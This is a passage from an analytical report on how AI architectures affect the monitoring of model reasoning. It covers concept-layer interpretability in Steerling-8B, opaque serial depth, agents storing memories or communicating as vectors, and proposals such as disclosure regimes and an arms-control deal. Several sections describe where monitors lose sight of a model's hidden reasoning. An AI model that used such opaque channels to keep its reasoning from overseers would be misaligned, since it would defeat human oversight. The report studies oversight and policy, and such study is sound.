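The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits its final vector into three parts just before choosing a token:

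final vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has a vector for each of more than 33,000 named concepts, which it learned from text that another model labelled. It also learned about three times as many concepts that nobody specified in advance. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so an overseer can calculate exactly how much each part contributed. For example, if the three parts add 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score for "retry", the total is 5.

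Guide Labs kept the remainder because readable concepts alone weren't enough. In a small experiment, removing it lowered accuracy on a common-sense sentence completion test from about 36 to 31 percent. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the same weakness in similar designs, because a fixed list of concepts may leave out information the task requires. In the finished base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 percent of the contributions to token scores.

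Madsen and colleagues describe the remaining drop in performance as small and fixed. They trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation and found that the gap didn't grow. However, the concept layer made up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This shrinking share could hide another drop in performance that grows with model size.

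Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8 percent. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6 percent on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4 percent for five such models. Guide Labs didn't compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without concepts, so it is unclear how much of either gap comes from the design.

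On a long task, a monitor could track the active concepts for every token with little compute. But the concept layer comes after all the transformer layers, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the model arrived at them. The transformer layers produce the KV cache, which is no easier to read than in an ordinary model. The named concepts also mostly describe what a text is about, which may not reveal what an agent intends.

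Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, but it passes only tokens from one round to the next, so it avoids the mixed vectors used in DiffusionGemma. Those vectors led Redwood Research to count DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps as unreadable.

Codebook features, another design in the survey, might make more of the working memory readable. They replace a model's internal vectors with combinations of a few entries from a learned list. The model learns the entries without labels, so people still have to work out what each one means.

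### Would the results hold in larger models?

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently, as Steerling-8B did. Madsen and colleagues first tested a schedule for hiding more and more of the text during training on a model with about a billion parameters, where it looked slightly better than the alternative. In the full run, the same schedule lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best. The named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap late in the run, which hadn't happened in the small tests. Another 150 billion tokens of training, with a different schedule, repaired much of the damage.

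The best reply is that researchers can measure how a design changes with size and use the trend to predict results for a larger model. Madsen and colleagues did this for four measures of readability, all of which had improved as the small models grew. Three of the predictions were close, and on the fourth measure the larger model was more readable than predicted.

Their forecast of prediction error was less exact. They expected a loss of 2.61, but Steerling-8B's was 2.72, so its perplexity was about 12 percent higher than forecast. In Moonshot's experiments, the best hybrid and full attention differed by about 2 percent. A company could use a forecast like this to identify a design that will fail badly, but not to tell whether the alignment tax will be 2 percent or 10.

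OpenAI expects weight-sparse models to stay far behind leading models. Their usefulness for leading models therefore depends on whether bridges between a sparse model and an ordinary one still work when the ordinary model is much larger.

Early stopping would be easier to test at scale because a company can add it to a model after pretraining. The company could train a current model with several values of λ and run OpenAI's monitorability tests on each version. If monitors didn't catch more as the model used fewer layers, there would be little reason to build early stopping into the next model.

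## Proposals for how labs should weigh architecture against oversight

Tests like these can measure how much a design helps or hinders monitors, but the company still has to decide how much capability to give up for easier monitoring. Several organisations have proposed ways to make that decision. The proposals range in strength from leaving it to the company's own judgement to letting governments ban a design.

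### A norm with room for exceptions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published the issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. The brief recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until tools for reading a model's internals provide similar insight. It also recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them to guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a company might reject a change that would make its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

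That is an easy case, because the gain is small and the loss is large. The brief gives no rule for a design that cuts costs greatly but reduces monitorability moderately, which is closer to the choice companies face with long-running agents. The preference about architecture applies only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. A company could therefore follow the brief and still release a much deeper model if it judged the benefits large enough, and outsiders would have no way to check that judgement.

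### Verified reports of depth

A week after GPT-6 Astra's release, Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which would let outsiders see how companies make this trade-off. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and a third party would verify the figures. The reports would cover every internal general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes never meant for release, partly because a design is easier to drop early in its development.

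A company could report the depth of its models without publishing their exact design by giving it as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. Redwood Research suggests reporting the deepest model in real use, as well as typical figures for the models that staff use widely. The third party might not need to see the architecture either, since it could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

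Measuring depth can miss unreadable communication between agents, so under the proposal companies would also disclose whether agents use vectors to communicate or store shared memories, and whether they pass parts of their KV caches to one another. Another possible check is to compare a new method's gains in no-CoT capability with its gains in overall capability. If no-CoT capability rises much more than expected from past progress, the method may be adding hidden reasoning.

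Companies would also share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new design makes a leading model much deeper.

Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability in its research. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into these architectures. The proposal doesn't forbid any of them, so a company could comply with a policy of accepting large losses of monitorability for small performance gains, but its rivals, customers and government would know about it.

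*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends a broader set of disclosures. It scores 21 candidates on five criteria, for a maximum of 25 points. Giving qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought scored highest, at 22. Disclosing details of the architecture scored 17. It received only two of five points for how likely companies are to agree, because the information is commercially sensitive. The paper recommends both disclosures because a model can write a chain of thought without needing it.

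### From a burden of proof to an arms control deal

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further in *The case for reasoning transparency*, a September 2026 essay for Google's DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, a developer that moves away from chain of thought would have to show that its model is no harder to monitor. Company commitments, or possibly regulation, would preserve transparent architectures. Showing that a new design is no harder to monitor could be difficult, since the evidence may come only after training, as it did for DiffusionGemma.

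*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and sketches ways to verify compliance with each. Domestic policy could mean a legal requirement or, more modestly, a condition on which AI systems a government buys. The right choice depends on how the benefit to society compares with the monitorability tax, which the paper defines as the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability.

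Delaney and colleagues make some recommendations that apply whatever the tax turns out to be. They want developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, and governments to prepare to verify compliance before there is a rule to enforce. They also want outside researchers to develop ways of monitoring new architectures, in case efforts to keep the existing architectures fail.

The most far-reaching proposal is Plan A, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate leading AI development. Researchers on each side could see the other's training code and architecture designs and run experiments on its models. If one side objected to a design, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it. The deal would solve the problem of secret architectures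 but require companies to give up nearly all their trade secrets.

### How likely is a harmful change?

The case for these stronger measures depends on how likely companies are to adopt opaque architectures and how much harm that would do. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues addressed both questions for AISI in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

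The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in hidden internal states would become dominant, but UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says such architectures "would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged". The institute adds that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

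The report also warns about future agents that store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions. According to a post by its lead author, Taylor, the report's main recommendations are that developers preserve text-based memory and reasoning where possible, keep logs that let investigators reproduce an incident, and forecast in their risk assessments whether these properties will last. Otherwise, an argument for a model's safety could stop being valid without anyone noticing.

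This covers more of a model's working memory than the Forum's preference, which a company could satisfy with an agent that reasons in words but saves its notes as vectors. The report's likelihood ratings apply only until AI can fully automate AI research, so they exclude the far more capable systems that might come later.

### Why companies might not stay readable

Delaney and colleagues call keeping architectures monitorable a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers did so, but each may fear that a rival will outcompete it by switching to a less monitorable one.

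Suppose companies A and B both have readable models. A company that switches to an opaque design saves one point in costs every six months and wins four points' worth of business from the other. But with each switch, both companies also lose two points, because a serious accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The table uses these invented numbers to show the results for A and then B, compared with both staying readable.

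| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 0, 0 | −6, 3 |
| A switches | 3, −6 | −3, −3 |

A is three points better off by switching, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both switch and each ends up three points worse off than if neither had. The business they take from each other cancels out, leaving each with one point of savings and four points of added risk. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

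The outcome depends on the size of the tax. If switching saved half a point and won only one point of business, a company would lose more than it gained by switching, and both companies would stay readable without any agreement. If switching saved six points, each company would be two points better off when both switched. They would then have no reason to agree to stay readable, and only a government could make them.

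The benefits that companies lose by avoiding hard-to-monitor designs vary widely in practice. Companies might agree among themselves to forgo the modest savings in training compute that SMELT found for looping. They would probably give up a hybrid's much faster output on very long texts only if the law required it, at least where their customers run agents on such texts.

### What could make cooperation last

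Verification helps because a company gains less from switching to an opaque model if its rivals find out soon. Suppose B will switch as soon as it learns that A has. With reports every six months, A gains three points in the first half-year and loses three in each one after that, so it is worse off overall after the first year. With reports every two years, A gains 12 points before B reacts and stays ahead for four years. A company that expects the race to be over by then would switch. B would also need time to train a new model, which would extend A's lead in both cases. B's threat to switch works only if B is willing to build an opaque model, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

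In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly confirm or refute. Opaque serial depth is a more promising basis for such claims because anyone who knows the architecture can calculate it. But companies would first have to agree on what counts as readable, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood still disagree about that.

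Anyone can easily verify an open-weight model's architecture, but its developer may have no reason to join an agreement. Suppose such a developer releases a cheap opaque model and takes five points of business from both A and B. Each could win those points back by switching to an opaque model, even if the other also switched, so both would end up two points better off than if they had stayed readable. An agreement that would hold between two companies could therefore collapse because of a third developer.

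Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. A pact not to use a cheaper architecture could count as such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety. The legal risk is lower if each company publishes its own policy, as Redwood proposes, or if a government sets the rule. Reporting through a third party could also help, because rivals would learn a model's depth without seeing its design.

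Customers could change the payoffs without any agreement. If switching lost a company more than three points of business from customers who insist on audits, the company would be better off not switching. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and a bank or hospital that has to explain an agent's decisions might want to avoid it. So far there is more evidence that customers care about price. Kahn reports that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models. Customers would also have to rely on outside auditors, since the Forum declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought because it worries that public scrutiny would push companies to clean them up.

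### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has said the most about preserving monitoring, but it hasn't put a number on its limit for further losses or published Astra's loop count. Kahn reports that Pachocki called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring "a core goal of our current research program". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. A promise never to hide reasoning on purpose would therefore not have prevented the decline.

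In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "generally seek" to share information about architectures with outside evaluators when this is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. It warned, in a passage quoted by Davies and Bearman, that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to risk. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic relies little on monitorable reasoning in its risk report, and infers that preserving it wasn't a top priority.

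Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon allows giving evaluators "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities" if proportionate to a specific purpose. The report calls monitoring the model "more challenging compared to past models" but still describes the reasoning as legible and informative. Shah and Dragan's essay argues for commitments on architecture, but it doesn't bind the company.

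None of these statements rules out an architecture or sets a maximum depth. Davies and Bearman compared the three companies' disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and rated all three "partial" on outside access and architecture. They gave all three full marks for reporting how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. They conclude that companies could feasibly make all the disclosures, since at least one company has reported on each, though no company's reporting on architecture was rated more than partial.

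That comparison leaves out Chinese developers. Moonshot and MiniMax didn't mention monitoring in the product announcements and technical explanations of their designs, but either company may still have a safety policy on architecture that those documents didn't cover.

So few norms are written down that it is hard to support Steven Adler's claim that OpenAI seemed to have crossed a red line, if the press report about Astra was true. Adler wrote this before Pachocki explained how limited the change was. The nearest written norms are the Forum's brief and the recommendations of Korbak and colleagues, and both let the developer decide. Many safety researchers treated readable reasoning as something companies shouldn't give up, but nobody had defined how much extra depth would count as giving it up. OpenAI could therefore use loops and still say it was preserving monitoring.

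Kokotajlo's call for an industry standard addresses this gap. He asked Pachocki to lead the effort and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. The hardest part would be choosing a limit, since Fabien Roger's is far higher than any that Geoffrey Irving thinks would achieve much.

Publicity alone may not be enough either. Astra's decline in monitorability drew criticism from researchers and questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released the model anyway, while openly acknowledging the decline.

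### The case against fixing an architecture

One objection is that a rule could halt progress. If companies had agreed to use only standard transformers, Moonshot couldn't have released K3. A limit on depth would be less restrictive, since companies could adopt any new design that stayed below it. But it might still exclude designs that would turn out to be readable, and companies would have little reason to train large versions of them to check.

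A long freeze could also end badly if the agreement collapsed after several years, because companies would suddenly apply far more computing power to designs that nobody had studied at that scale. A ban on researching these designs would increase this risk, while Redwood's proposal reduces it by allowing the research and making the results visible.

Another objection is that the text the rule protects is becoming less informative anyway as pretraining improves. If so, the rule would only allow more time to develop replacements, and a large loss of performance would become harder to justify as the text revealed less.

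Davies and Bearman want companies to report how much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and to reconsider how much priority to give to preserving the chain of thought if the difference shrinks. Someone would still have to find out why it shrank. Monitors may have become better at judging actions, which would make a rule to preserve the chain of thought less necessary, or the reasoning may have become uninformative, which would mean the rule had failed.

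Preserving readable reasoning could also draw effort away from interpretability. A company that relies on its models' text may see less need for tools that read activations, and would be badly prepared if the text stopped being informative. Redwood Research's observation about Anthropic shows that a leading developer can already base most of its safety argument on other evidence. However, *Loss of Oversight* finds that the newer methods aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Many of its experts thought training models to be more honest could eventually become central to oversight, but most of that work is at an early stage.

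Finally, companies might learn to improve their monitorability scores without making their models easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make this harder. But if each company chooses its own test, nobody can compare the results, and a company can't tell from them whether its rivals are making the same sacrifice for monitorability.
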